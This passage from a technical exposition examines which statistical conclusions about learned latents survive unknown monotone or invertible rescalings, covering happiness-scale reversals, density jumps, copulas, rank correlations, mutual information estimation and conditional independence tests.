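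The second part of their argument concerns survey data, which record only a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", rather than the latent itself. Researchers usually assume that happiness has a normal distribution in each group on some scale, and estimate the means and variances from the shares of answers. The cumulative distributions of two normals with different variances always cross, so the ranking of means survives every increasing rescaling of happiness only if the variances are exactly equal.

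When the variances differ, an exponential map is enough to reverse the ranking. If X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then exp(cX) has the mean exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), which rises with the variance as well as with μ. The two groups have equal means at

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²).

Beyond this value, the group with the larger variance has the higher average. If c is negative, the map needed is −exp(−|c|X), which skews the distribution to the left, so larger variance lowers the average.

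In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this to nine well-known research questions. They compare the skewness required for each reversal with the skewness of US incomes and wealth, whose means lie at the 74th and 80th percentiles. Because c depends on the units of each analysis, its values are comparable only within a row.

| Result if happiness is normal | Reverses at about | For comparison |
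|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than single men | c = 0.32 | c = 0.54 gives the skewness of US incomes |
| Married women are happier than single women | c = −2.69 | The mean for married women falls in the lowest 0.1% of their distribution |
| US happiness fell as income per head rose | c = −0.68 | c = −2.10 gives the skewness of incomes, to the left |
| US women's happiness fell relative to men's | c = −4.7 | c = −2.10 gives the skewness of incomes, to the left |
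| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | c = 1.41 | c = 0.65 gives the skewness of wealth |

Some results are easier to reverse than others. A mild stretch at the top of the scale makes single men happier on average than married men, but reversing the result for women requires a scale on which almost everyone is above average. Country rankings can be even more fragile. Nigeria ranks first of 59 countries under a strongly right-skewed scale and last under the corresponding left-skewed one, though Uzbekistan stays in the top eight throughout. Bond and Lang only tried exponential maps, so milder maps of another shape may also reverse these results.

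Bond and Lang's analysis of the Moving to Opportunity experiment shows why it matters whether we see the latent or only categories of it. The experiment offered poor families in US public housing a voucher to move to a less poor area. Among families who used it, 26.2% later called themselves very happy and 17.4% not too happy, against 24.2% and 28.8% of comparable control families. The movers are ahead at both thresholds, so no increasing renumbering of the three answers can give the control families the higher average. Bond and Lang reverse the result by fitting normal distributions, which give the control families a lower mean but a wider spread. The fitted distributions cross at the 83rd percentile, inside the "very happy" category, so the reversal depends on differences among very happy people that the survey did not record. With a continuous learned latent, we see the values at the top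 and can check dominance there directly.

Bond and Lang also reject the assumption that different groups use the answers in the same way, wherever they can test it. Disabled respondents, for example, seem to have a lower standard for calling themselves satisfied. This objection doesn't apply to latents from a single encoder, because the encoder applies the same map to every input.

### How often do plausible rescalings change the result?

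The main reply to Bond and Lang is that some increasing maps are more plausible than others. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue that people use response scales roughly linearly. They find that a reversal is impossible or implausible for many demographic variables in German survey data.

Their test for whether a reversal is impossible extends the dominance condition to regressions. They replace the answer r with a variable that is 1 if r is at or below category k and 0 otherwise, and run the same regression for each k. If the coefficient of interest has the same sign at every k, no increasing relabelling of the answers can reverse its sign in the original regression, because the coefficient under any such labels is a weighted sum of these coefficients, with weights that all have the same sign. With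 two groups and no other variables, each coefficient is the difference between the groups in the share of answers at or below k, so the test reduces to the dominance condition.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) then measured how far a scale must depart from equal spacing before a result reverses. Its index C is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. If four answers stood for 1, 2, 4 and 8, C would be about 0.38.

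To find out which values of C are realistic, they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place the eleven possible answers on a line at the distances they had in mind. The sliders started at random positions so that the layout didn't suggest equal spacing. In the preferred analysis, the average C was 0.174, and about 36% of respondents said they had meant the spacing to be equal. Other methods mostly gave similar or somewhat lower values. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10, and comparing the ratings with their actual heights gave a C of 0.14.

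Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 regression coefficients from 73 papers in leading economics journals. If any increasing relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the coefficients can change sign. If C is limited to the realistic range of 0.15 to 0.20, about 25% can. Most of these coefficients belong to control variables that the papers never discuss. Among the estimates on which the papers base their conclusions, almost none that were significant at the 5% level can change sign within that range. But estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lose significance under realistic relabellings, and the relative sizes of effects vary a good deal even when their signs don't.

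We think this answers much of the practical worry about happiness surveys. It does not answer the second part of Bond and Lang's argument, because relabelling the answers does not show how people are distributed within each category. Kaiser and Lepinteur address that question separately. They measured life satisfaction both in categories and on a continuous scale, and the regression coefficients were nearly identical.

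The reply is much weaker for learned latents. Survey respondents see evenly spaced numbers, and many try to use them evenly. A learned model fits equally well with z or its cube, so we have no comparable reason to expect a small C. The method still applies, so we can report whether one group dominates another and, if not, how strongly the coordinate would have to bend to reverse the difference in means. A reader with outside knowledge of the scale can then judge whether such a bend is likely.

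### Peaks come and go, but jumps and gaps remain

Researchers often plot a histogram of a learned latent, see two humps and conclude that there are two kinds of input. This inference doesn't survive either. If h is smooth and strictly increasing, the density of h(Z) at the point h(z) is

p(z)/h′(z),

where p is the density of Z and h′ is the slope of h. A peak can therefore come from a region where h happens to be flat.

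Let Z be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its density has no peaks, and let

h(z) = z + sin(4πz)/(8π).

The slope of h varies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the density of h(Z) has two peaks of height 2, at 0.25 and 0.75, and falls to 0.67 between them. Applying the inverse of h removes both peaks. More generally, if a latent has a smooth, positive density on an interval, converting the latent to its quantile makes the density uniform.

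A jump in the density, however, survives the map. Suppose the density of Z is 1.5 just below some point τ and 0.5 just above it. The formula divides both numbers by the same |h′(τ)|, so the density of h(Z) jumps at h(τ). The heights on the two sides depend on the choice of h, but their ratio is still 3 to 1, or 1 to 3 if h is decreasing, because the sides then change places.

This argument requires h to be a diffeomorphism, meaning a smooth map with a smooth inverse. A map that is only continuous and increasing can have a kink at τ, with three times the slope on one side, which removes the jump. The quantile map has such a kink, so converting to quantiles erases jumps. We can therefore interpret a jump only if the identifiability theorem guarantees smooth maps.

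Gaps are more robust, because if no input has a value between 1 and 2, then no input has a learned value between h(1) and h(2), for any h that is continuous and increasing on the whole interval. Such an h can change the width of the gap, but not its existence or the share of inputs on each side. Two humps are therefore evidence of two groups if the stretch between them is empty, but not if it is only a shallow valley.

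### Using jumps to find the latents

So far we have assumed that some theorem separates the latents. Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, use the persistence of jumps to help separate them. They prove that a diffeomorphism of the whole latent vector can neither create nor remove a genuine discontinuity in the joint density, meaning one that we cannot remove by redefining the density on a set of probability zero. Their theorem needs no auxiliary variable or intervention, and it allows the latents to be statistically dependent.

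It requires instead that the jumps line up with the latents. Latent Z_i has an independent discontinuity at τ if the joint density is discontinuous at every point of the support where Z_i = τ, whatever the other latents are. With two latents, this is a straight wall across the support, parallel to one axis. The theorem assumes that

- the decoder is a diffeomorphism;
- the interior of the support is connected;
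- the discontinuities consist of finitely many such walls, at least one for each latent, and each wall is connected and cuts the support in two;
- one can choose one wall per latent so that the chosen walls meet at a single point and each of them crosses all the walls of the other latents.

Suppose a smooth encoder's learned latents also have a density whose discontinuities form a grid parallel to the axes. Then the theorem implies that the cells of the learned grid correspond to the cells of the true one, though the latents may be renumbered and some may be reversed. If Z_1 has walls at 0.5 and 2, and we know whether the corresponding learned latent is reversed, we can tell for every input whether Z_1 is below 0.5, between the walls or above 2.

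The proof is based on where the map from true to learned latents sends each wall. Each wall is a smooth connected surface, so its image is one too, and the image must lie within the learned grid. The image can't turn from one wall of that grid onto a perpendicular one, because a smooth surface has no corners. So each true wall maps onto exactly one learned wall. Walls that cross still cross under the map, and parallel walls still don't meet, so we can tell which walls belong to the same latent. Finally, a wall between two parallel walls stays between them, so the order of parallel walls is either preserved or completely reversed.

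The theorem guarantees nothing within a cell, where the learned coordinates may still mix the true latents. "A is higher than B" is therefore justified only when A and B lie on different sides of a wall. This is less than an elementwise map provides, but it may be close to the best possible without further assumptions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a result that even knowing the latent distribution exactly isn't enough to identify the latents, because a diffeomorphism can slide points along surfaces of equal density without changing the distribution. The walls prevent such sliding from moving a point into another cell.

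Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that physical equilibria produce such walls, since people usually stand or lie and are rarely tilted at 45 degrees. They also find sharp changes in density, roughly parallel to the axes, in a catalogue of exoplanets and in motion-capture data. But a finite sample can show only a steep slope in the estimated density, not a true discontinuity, and a smooth map can also produce a steep slope if its own slope changes quickly. So in practice the method also requires a decoder that doesn't bend too abruptly. The paper tested the idea only on linear decoders.

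*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) later introduced Cliff, a method for nonlinear decoders that adds three penalties to the training of an encoder. The first is low when the density of each learned latent changes steeply at a few points and little elsewhere. The second is low when these cliffs in one latent stay at the same positions as another latent varies. The third keeps each latent spread out, because the encoder could otherwise make the first penalty low by mapping all inputs to a few values. Cliff estimates densities only for single latents and pairs, because density estimates become unreliable in higher dimensions.

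The most relevant test used images of two coloured balls, whose four coordinates had three or four jumps each. The score was the mean correlation coefficient, here the average absolute rank correlation between true and learned latents after the best one-to-one matching, scaled to 100. Cliff scored 71.1, compared with 60.5 for a method based on finding latents whose ranges don't depend on each other and 37.8 for additive decoders, which did poorly because the balls overlapped. On simpler synthetic data with two latents, Cliff scored 94.1 and the range-based method 91.6.

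Cliff also did best on Shapes3D, a standard set of rendered scenes in which the assumption of jumps doesn't clearly hold. Its score for whether each learned latent tracks only one true latent was 80.3, against 70.6 and 69.7 for two alternatives. But Barin Pacela and colleagues chose the training settings by this same score, which can't be computed without the true latents, and a user with new data wouldn't have those. None of these scores directly measures whether inputs land in the right cells, which is what the theorem guarantees. A rank correlation of 71 on images built to satisfy the assumptions suggests that the learned order is still often wrong.

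## Dependence between latents: copulas, rank correlation and mutual information

Suppose that larger balls tend to appear under brighter lamps. One model might learn the ball's diameter and the lamp's brightness, and another the cube of the diameter and the logarithm of the brightness. A scatterplot of the two latents could follow a straight line in the first model and a steep curve in the second, so a linear relationship between the latents in one model may not hold in the other. We can still tell from either model that larger balls tend to appear under brighter lamps, provided we know whether each latent increases or decreases with the quantity it represents.

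Sklar's theorem separates the part of a joint distribution that the unknown functions can change from the part that they can't. Let F be the joint distribution function of the latents, and let F_1 to F_n be their individual distribution functions, called the marginals. Then there is a copula C with

F(z_1, …, z_n) = C(F_1(z_1), …, F_n(z_n)).

The copula C is a joint distribution function on the unit cube, with each coordinate uniform between 0 and 1. If all the marginals are continuous, only one C satisfies the equation. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform* (2013) includes a full proof. Most authors cite a 1959 paper by Abe Sklar for the theorem, though *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)* (2023) points out that it doesn't appear there in its modern form.

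For continuous latents, the copula C is the joint distribution of the quantiles U_i = F_i(Z_i). As we saw for a single latent, an increasing map doesn't change quantiles. If we apply an increasing function to each latent, possibly a different one for each, every photograph keeps all its quantiles, so C stays the same.

The copula contains everything about the joint distribution that is unchanged by all increasing maps of the individual latents. Suppose two sets of latents have the same copula, and the values of each latent fill an interval. Let F_i and G_i be the marginal distribution functions of the i-th latent in the two sets. Applying F_i and then the inverse of G_i is an increasing map, and together these maps carry the first joint distribution to the second. The table of ranks plays the same role for a finite sample.

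### Reversing one latent of a pair

Write U and V for the quantiles of two latents, and suppose that a model learns the first one upside down. Its quantile is then 1 − U, and the new copula is

C'(u, v) = P(1 − U ≤ u, V ≤ v) = P(U ≥ 1 − u, V ≤ v) = v − C(1 − u, v).

For example, if both latents lie below their medians in 40% of photographs, then C(0.5, 0.5) = 0.4. The reversal changes this share to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, or 10%. Reversing the second latent as well gives the copula u + v − 1 + C(1 − u, 1 − v), and the share returns to 40%.

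Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, two common measures of association, depend only on the copula. Two photographs drawn at random are concordant if the one with the larger ball also has the brighter lamp, and discordant if it has the dimmer one. Kendall's tau is the probability of a concordant pair minus the probability of a discordant pair. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the quantiles U and V. Increasing maps change neither measure. Reversing one of the two latents changes the sign of both measures, and reversing both latents leaves the signs unchanged. So if we measure strength by the absolute value of tau or rho, we can tell whether latents 1 and 2 are more strongly associated than latents 1 and 3 even when we don't know any directions.

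SAS's *Dependence Measures* lists tail dependence as a third basic type of measure, alongside linear and rank correlation. Tail dependence describes how often two variables are extreme together. The lower coefficient is the limit, as q approaches 0, of the probability that V is at most q given that U is at most q. The upper coefficient is the corresponding limit of the probability that V is above 1 − q given that U is above 1 − q.

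Reversal affects tail dependence differently from rank correlation, because it moves the extremes to another corner of the unit square. Consider the copula C(u, v) = uv/(u + v − uv), a member of the Clayton family. If the first latent is in its lowest 1%, the second is also in its lowest 1% with a probability of about 50%, but for the highest 1% the probability is only 2%. In the limit, the lower tail coefficient is 0.5 and the upper one is 0. Reversing both latents exchanges the two coefficients. Reversing only one makes both coefficients 0, because the joint extremes now occur where one latent is very high and the other very low. If the directions are unknown, we therefore can't conclude that two latents "collapse together", and we have to check all four corners before concluding that joint extremes are rare, even if both coefficients are 0.

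### The sign that three latents have in common

With two latents of unknown direction, the sign of tau carries no information. With three, some information about signs survives. Let s_i be −1 if latent i is reversed and +1 if it isn't. The learned tau between latents i and j is s_i·s_j·τ_ij, so the product of all three is

(s_1 s_2 τ_12)(s_1 s_3 τ_13)(s_2 s_3 τ_23) = (s_1 s_2 s_3)² τ_12 τ_13 τ_23 = τ_12 τ_13 τ_23.

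Each reversal changes two of the three signs, so their product is the same under all eight patterns of reversal, although any single sign can change.

Suppose that three jointly Gaussian latents have a correlation of −0.4 for every pair. Kendall's tau is then −0.26 for each pair, and the product of the three taus is −0.018. If we reverse the first latent, two of the taus become positive and the third stays negative. No choice of latents to reverse makes all three taus positive, although some choice does whenever the product is positive.

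The sign of the product can rule out an explanation. Suppose one hidden factor, such as the time of day, produces all the associations, so that each latent tends either to rise or to fall with the factor, and the latents are independent once the factor is known. If we reversed the latents that fall, all three would tend to rise together and no tau would be negative. The product can't be negative under this hypothesis, so the three latents in the example need another explanation.

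For more than three latents, a convention makes the signs comparable between models. The analyst picks a latent whose tau with each of the others is nonzero, then reverses the others where necessary to make these taus positive. All remaining signs are then the same in every equivalent model, so two laboratories that use the convention will report the same ones, but it doesn't reveal the latents' true directions.

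### Linear correlation under an exponential map

Let X and Y be two latents that are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. The invariant measures then have simple formulas:

- Spearman's rho is (6/π)·arcsin(ρ/2).
- Kendall's tau is (2/π)·arcsin(ρ).
- The mutual information is −½·ln(1 − ρ²) nats.

Now suppose that a model learns exp(aX) and exp(bY) with a and b positive. The mean of the exponential of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s² is exp(s²/2), and aX + bY has variance a² + b² + 2ρab. The covariance of the learned latents is therefore exp((a² + b²)/2)·(exp(ρab) − 1). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between lognormal variables:

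(exp(ρab) − 1) / √((exp(a²) − 1)(exp(b²) − 1)).

| Learned latents | ρ | Spearman | Kendall | Mutual information | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.8 | 0.786 | 0.590 | 0.511 | 0.80 |
| exp(X) and exp(Y) | 0.8 | 0.786 | 0.590 | 0.511 | 0.71 |
| exp(2X) and exp(2Y) | 0.8 | 0.786 | 0.590 | 0.511 | 0.44 |
| X and Y | −0.8 | −0.786 | −0.590 | 0.511 | −0.80 |
| exp(2X) and exp(2Y) | −0.8 | −0.786 | −0.590 | 0.511 | −0.02 |

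The two latents in the last row look unrelated, although they determine each other as closely as in the first row. After the exponential map, a few very large values account for most of the variance. When one latent is very large, the other is near its lower limit of 0, which is only slightly below its mean, so these inputs contribute little negative covariance.

A positive association can almost vanish in the same way if the two unknown functions bend in opposite directions. The functions exp(2x) and −exp(−2y) are both increasing, but the first stretches high values and the second stretches low ones. With ρ = 0.8, the learned latents have a correlation of only 0.02.

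We can't rely on linear correlations to rank pairs by strength either. Suppose one pair of latents has a true correlation of 0.8 and another has 0.6. If a model learns the first pair as exp(2X) and exp(2Y) and the second pair without distortion, the correlations between the learned latents are 0.44 and 0.60. Spearman's rho is 0.79 for the first pair and 0.58 for the second in every model. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, describe the same difficulty in physics, where the correlation between two observables can differ greatly from the correlation between their logarithms.

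Maximal correlation also removes the effect of the map. It is the highest correlation that any functions f(X) and g(Y) with finite variance can reach. No invertible map h of either variable changes it, because undoing h and then applying f is also one of the functions allowed. For two jointly Gaussian latents it equals |ρ|, so transforming each latent separately could not have raised the 0.8 in the table.

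Maximal correlation is 0 only for independent variables, but a value of 1 doesn't mean the dependence is strong. Suppose two latents always enter their top 1% together and are otherwise independent. The two functions that equal 1 in the top 1% and 0 elsewhere correlate perfectly, so the maximal correlation is 1, but the mutual information is only 0.056 nats.

### When the sign of a covariance is safe

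In the table, the linear correlation shrinks but keeps its sign. In other cases the sign can change. Suppose three photographs have the values (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) on two latents. Their linear correlation is 0.5. If each learned latent takes the values 0, 10 and 11 where the true one takes 1, 2 and 3, the photographs become (0, 10), (10, 0) and (11, 11), and the correlation is −0.35. Spearman's rho is 0.5 in both cases.

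Lehmann (1966), in *Some Concepts of Dependence*, introduced a condition that excludes such reversals of sign. Two variables are positively quadrant dependent if

P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) ≥ P(X ≤ x)·P(Y ≤ y) for all x and y.

Being low on one latent then never makes an input less likely to be low on the other, wherever we set the two thresholds. In copula terms, the condition is C(u, v) ≥ uv for all u and v, so it still holds after any increasing map of each latent.

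An identity due to Hoeffding connects the condition to the covariance. Let (X', Y') be an independent copy of (X, Y). Then 2·Cov(X, Y) is the mean of (X − X')(Y − Y'). We can write X − X' as an integral over all thresholds x, with an integrand of +1 where x separates the two values and X is the larger, −1 where X' is the larger, and 0 elsewhere. Doing the same for Y and taking the mean gives

Cov(X, Y) = ∬ [P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) − P(X ≤ x)·P(Y ≤ y)] dx dy.

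Under Lehmann's condition the integrand is never negative, so the covariance is nonnegative for every pair of increasing maps for which it exists. If the condition fails at some pair of thresholds, we can use the S-shaped functions that reversed the ranking of group means. As they become steeper at those thresholds, the covariance approaches the difference at that point, which is negative. A positive covariance therefore stays positive under all increasing maps if and only if the latents are positively quadrant dependent.

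Jointly Gaussian latents with a positive correlation satisfy the condition. The three photographs don't, because none has the lowest value on both latents, while independence would give that combination a probability of one ninth. If one latent may be reversed, the inequality may reverse too, and we can conclude only that the covariance has the same sign under every increasing rescaling of the latents.

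### Why mutual information survives any invertible map

Rank correlations can miss strong dependence. If the lamp is bright for very small and very large balls and dim for medium ones, tau and rho can both be 0. Mutual information is 0 only if the two variables are independent. It is the mean, over all inputs, of the logarithm of a ratio:

I(X; Y) = E[ln(p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)))].

The ratio p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)) compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the latents were independent. Applying smooth invertible functions h_1 to x and h_2 to y divides p(x) by |h_1′(x)|, p(y) by |h_2′(y)|, and p(x, y) by the product of these two slopes. The slopes cancel, so the ratio is unchanged for every pair.

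The logarithm of the ratio for a single input is its pointwise mutual information. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.8, inputs two standard deviations above the mean on both latents are about 9.9 times as common as they would be under independence. Smooth invertible maps of each latent, including reversals, leave the ratio for every input unchanged, so they also preserve the distribution of pointwise mutual information over all inputs. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) calls this distribution, whose mean is the mutual information, the profile of the pair.

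Copulas lead to the same result. In *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas*, Holmsen, Øksnes and colleagues (2026) state Sklar's theorem for densities, by which the joint density is the product of the marginal densities and the copula density. The ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginals is therefore the copula density at the quantiles of the input, and reversing a coordinate only reflects the unit square.

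Applying an invertible function g to Y leaves its mutual information with X unchanged, even if g isn't smooth. By the data processing inequality, no function of Y can contain more information about X than Y itself, so I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y). Since we can also recover Y from g(Y), the same inequality gives I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; g(Y)), so the two are equal. This argument requires only that g and its inverse are measurable, which is true of all functions met in practice. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) mentions it alongside the arguments from copulas and pointwise values.

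Mutual information therefore remains valid even when the order of a latent's values is not recovered. Suppose two latents always have the same quantile, and the first has a gap in its values at the median, so that a model could exchange its lower and upper halves. This exchange would lower Spearman's rho from 1 to −0.5 and Kendall's tau from 1 to 0, but leave the mutual information unchanged. The argument also applies to groups of coordinates. When an additive decoder recovers the position of each ball only up to an invertible map of the plane, the mutual information between the positions of two balls is still determined, although the rank correlation between two single coordinates is not.

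Unlike the latents themselves, mutual information is on a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one pair shares twice as many nats as another. But it doesn't distinguish positive from negative dependence, and its value in the table is the same for ρ = 0.8 and ρ = −0.8.

### Comparing two populations

The same cancellation occurs when we compare two populations, provided one encoder produces both sets of latents. If p and q are the densities of a latent among treated and untreated patients, a smooth invertible map divides both by the same slope, so the ratio p/q at each input doesn't change. Neither does any quantity computed from the ratio and the shares of inputs at which it takes each value. An important example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mean of ln(p/q) over the first population. It is an f-divergence, meaning the mean of f(p/q) over the second population for some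 convex function f. Total variation, the largest difference between the two populations' probabilities of any event, is another. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the latents' actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

The Wasserstein distance can change under an invertible map h of the coordinate, because it measures how far we have to move one distribution to turn it into the other, and distance depends on the coordinate. Differential entropy, the mean of −ln p(x), changes by the mean of ln|h′(x)|. Suppose the latent is Gaussian with variance 1 in both groups, and its mean is 0 among the untreated and 1 among the treated. The last column uses quantiles in the untreated group.

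| Quantity | z | exp(z) | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of treated from untreated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.00 | 2.83 | 0.26 |
| Entropy of untreated | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of treated | 1.42 | 2.42 | −0.50 |

Even the comparison of entropies depends on the coordinate used. The treated patients have the same entropy as the untreated in the first coordinate, higher entropy in the second and lower entropy in the third. Mutual information does not have this problem. It equals the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y minus their joint entropy, and the corrections to these three terms under a change of coordinates cancel.

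An f-divergence measures how easily we can tell the two groups apart, not how far apart they are. If the groups don't overlap at all, the total variation is 1 however wide the gap between them is.

### Why estimates of mutual information change anyway

So far we have assumed that we know the distribution. In practice, we estimate mutual information from a finite sample, and most estimators use widths or distances in the learned coordinate.

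The problem is clearest when mutual information is estimated from a histogram. Suppose the model learns exp(2X) and exp(2Y) in the Gaussian example, and each latent's range over 10,000 inputs is divided into ten bins of equal width. The largest value is typically so extreme that the first bin contains about 99% of the inputs or more. Each binned latent then has less than 0.1 nats of entropy, so their mutual information must also be below 0.1, though the true value is 0.511. Bins with equal numbers of inputs would avoid this, because the map doesn't change which inputs share a bin.

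A more refined method comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. Their estimator, known as KSG, works as follows:

1. For each input, find the k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two inputs is the larger of their differences in x and in y.
2. Count the inputs that are closer than this neighbour in x alone, n_x, and in y alone, n_y.
3. Compute ψ(k) + ψ(N) minus the average of ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1), where N is the number of inputs and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

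The result is roughly the average logarithm of kN/(n_x·n_y). This ratio compares the share of inputs in a small box, k/N, with the product of the shares in the two strips that cross at the box. The derivation assumes the density is constant within each box. If an unknown function stretches one end of the scale, neighbours there lie far apart, so the boxes become large and the density varies a lot inside them.

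Holmes and Nemenman tested KSG on lognormal data whose logarithms had a correlation of 0.6, which makes the true mutual information 0.32 bits. Even with 10,000 points, every k they tried gave estimates far too low, and some estimates were negative, although mutual information cannot be. They then replaced each variable by its ranks and mapped the ranks to the quantiles of a standard normal distribution. The estimates no longer drifted with sample size and agreed for every k tested. Holmes and Nemenman concede that this example is easy, because the transformation makes the data jointly Gaussian. They also report that the same transformation gave stable estimates for protein activity in 335 mouse cells and for the intervals between nerve impulses in finches.

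*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) compared nine estimators of mutual information on forty tasks, using 10,000 points for each. The researchers built the tasks from distributions with known mutual information by applying maps that preserve it, some to each coordinate separately and some to several coordinates at once. The estimates were reliable in most tasks with two one-dimensional variables. But the researchers also lengthened the tails of Gaussian data by raising the absolute value of each coordinate to a power and keeping its sign. As the power grew, KSG, the neural estimators and a method that assumes Gaussian data all went from near-perfect to poor.

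Czyż and colleagues argue that for nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, a measure must be both invariant in theory to a model's remaining ambiguity and possible to estimate robustly.

### What ranking repairs

If we replace each latent by its ranks before estimating, an increasing map can't affect the estimate, since the estimator receives the same numbers. A decreasing map reflects the ranks, but this preserves the distances between them, so a distance-based method such as KSG is unaffected. Two laboratories with equivalent models and the same photographs therefore get the same KSG estimate. To compare two populations, we again have to rank all their inputs together.

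But the common estimate can still be wrong. Czyż and colleagues reran their benchmark after making every marginal uniform, which changed little and sometimes made the estimates worse. Making every marginal Gaussian helped with heavy-tailed Student distributions and with histograms in low dimensions, but the gains were minor overall. This doesn't contradict Holmes and Nemenman, whose data were difficult only because of their marginals. In a Student distribution, part of the difficulty lies in the copula, which ranking doesn't change.

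The scale to which we map the ranks also affects the estimation error. Foresti and colleagues tested Gaussian data and the same data transformed to uniform marginals, which leaves the copula unchanged. Over true mutual information from 0 to 10, the change to uniform marginals raised the mean error of KSG with k = 1 from 1.80 to 1.91. For WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, the error rose from 1.69 to 2.22 with k = 1 and from 1.48 to 1.59 with k = 5. Researchers who compare estimates should therefore use the same marginals as well as the same estimator.

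Holmsen and colleagues build the ranking into their estimator, VINE, which converts each variable to quantiles, estimates the copula density directly and averages its logarithm. VINE clearly outperformed the neural estimators on Gaussian data whose coordinates had been cubed, or squared with their signs kept, but it overestimated mutual information on Student-t data. For groups of variables, it assumes that the dependence between two variables, given some others, has the same form whatever values those others take. It doesn't need this assumption for a single pair of latents.

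In their VINE experiments, Holmsen and colleagues treated two variables as independent whenever the absolute value of Kendall's tau was below 0.1. This reduces noise, but it would also give zero mutual information between a ball's size and the brightness of a lamp that is bright only when the ball is very small or very large.

Ranking each coordinate separately can't undo a map that mixes coordinates. Czyż and colleagues took two independent Gaussian coordinates, one of which had a correlation of 0.8 with a third variable, and rotated each point by an angle that grows with its squared distance from the centre. This twists the pair into a spiral but leaves its mutual information with the third variable at 0.511 nats. The estimates generally got worse as the twist became stronger. In a related experiment, neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats on Gaussian data but became inaccurate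 at 2 nats after a spiral map. Foresti and colleagues found that all their estimators did much worse after neural networks had applied invertible maps to whole groups of coordinates. When a theorem recovers only groups of coordinates, such as the position of a ball in a plane, the mutual information between groups is still well defined but may be hard to estimate.

The usual bootstrap gives unreliable error bars for KSG because it resamples the data with replacement, and KSG treats the resulting duplicate points as very fine structure. With 200 points and a true value of 0.32 bits, Holmes and Nemenman obtained 0.32 ± 0.12 bits from independent samples but 1.32 ± 0.21 from bootstrap samples. They recommend splitting the data into non-overlapping parts, estimating the variance from these parts and extrapolating to the full sample, since the variance is inversely proportional to the number of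 points. We can use the same parts to check whether the estimate drifts with sample size, which is a sign of bias, without knowing the true latents.

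## Conditional independence, causal graphs and causal strength

Two latents can share information without either affecting the other. Larger balls might appear under brighter lamps only because the photographer brings out both in the evening. If the hour is a third latent, the ball's size and the lamp's brightness are independent given the hour. Methods that infer causes from data rely on conditional independences of this kind, so they work on learned latents only if elementwise maps preserve these independences.

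They do survive. Latents X and Y are conditionally independent given W if, for all sets A and B and almost every value w,

P(X ∈ A, Y ∈ B | W = w) = P(X ∈ A | W = w)·P(Y ∈ B | W = w).

Suppose a model learns f(X), g(Y) and h(W) in place of the true latents X, Y and W, where f, g and h are invertible. Then f(X) and g(Y) are independent given h(W) exactly when X and Y are independent given W. Because h is invertible, conditioning on h(W) = h(w) selects the same inputs as conditioning on W = w. Among those inputs, f(X) lies in A exactly when X lies in f⁻¹(A), and g(Y) lies in B exactly when Y lies in g⁻¹(B). These matching events have the same probabilities, so if X and Y are independent given W, f(X) and g(Y) are independent given h(W). The same argument with the inverse functions gives the converse.

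Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this for smooth maps by showing that the maps' slopes cancel in the densities. The argument above doesn't depend on smoothness, so it also applies to discrete latents with shuffled labels. W can also be a group of latents known only up to a joint invertible map, such as the two coordinates of a ball's position in a plane.

The map must be invertible, though. If a model recovers only |W|, conditioning on it groups inputs with W = 2 and W = −2 together. If X and Y both increase with W, they are dependent within that group.

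### The usual linear test fails

For continuous variables, researchers often test conditional independence with a partial correlation. They predict X and Y from W by linear regression and correlate the two sets of residuals. Let

X = W + e_1 and Y = W + e_2,

where W, e_1 and e_2 are independent standard normal variables. The residuals are e_1 and e_2, so the partial correlation is 0.

Now suppose the model learns W³. Its covariance with X is E[W⁴] = 3 and its variance is E[W⁶] = 15. Regression on W³ therefore removes 3²/15 = 0.6 from the variance of X, from the variance of Y and from their covariance. Before the regression, these were 2, 2 and 1, so the partial correlation is

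(1 − 0.6)/(2 − 0.6) = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29.

A straight line in W³ can't remove the whole effect of W, and what remains makes the residuals correlate. With only 100 photographs, the standard test already rejects independence at the 1% level, and a method that relies on this test adds a false edge between X and Y. As we saw, an exponential map can make a strong negative correlation almost vanish, and the same method would then usually miss a true edge.

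### Tests that respect the invariance

One remedy is to split the inputs into groups by quantile of W and look for dependence within each group. Monotone maps don't change these groups, but W still varies within each one. In the example, the pooled within-group correlation between X and Y is 0.27 with two equal groups and 0.04 with ten, so the number of groups has to grow with the sample.

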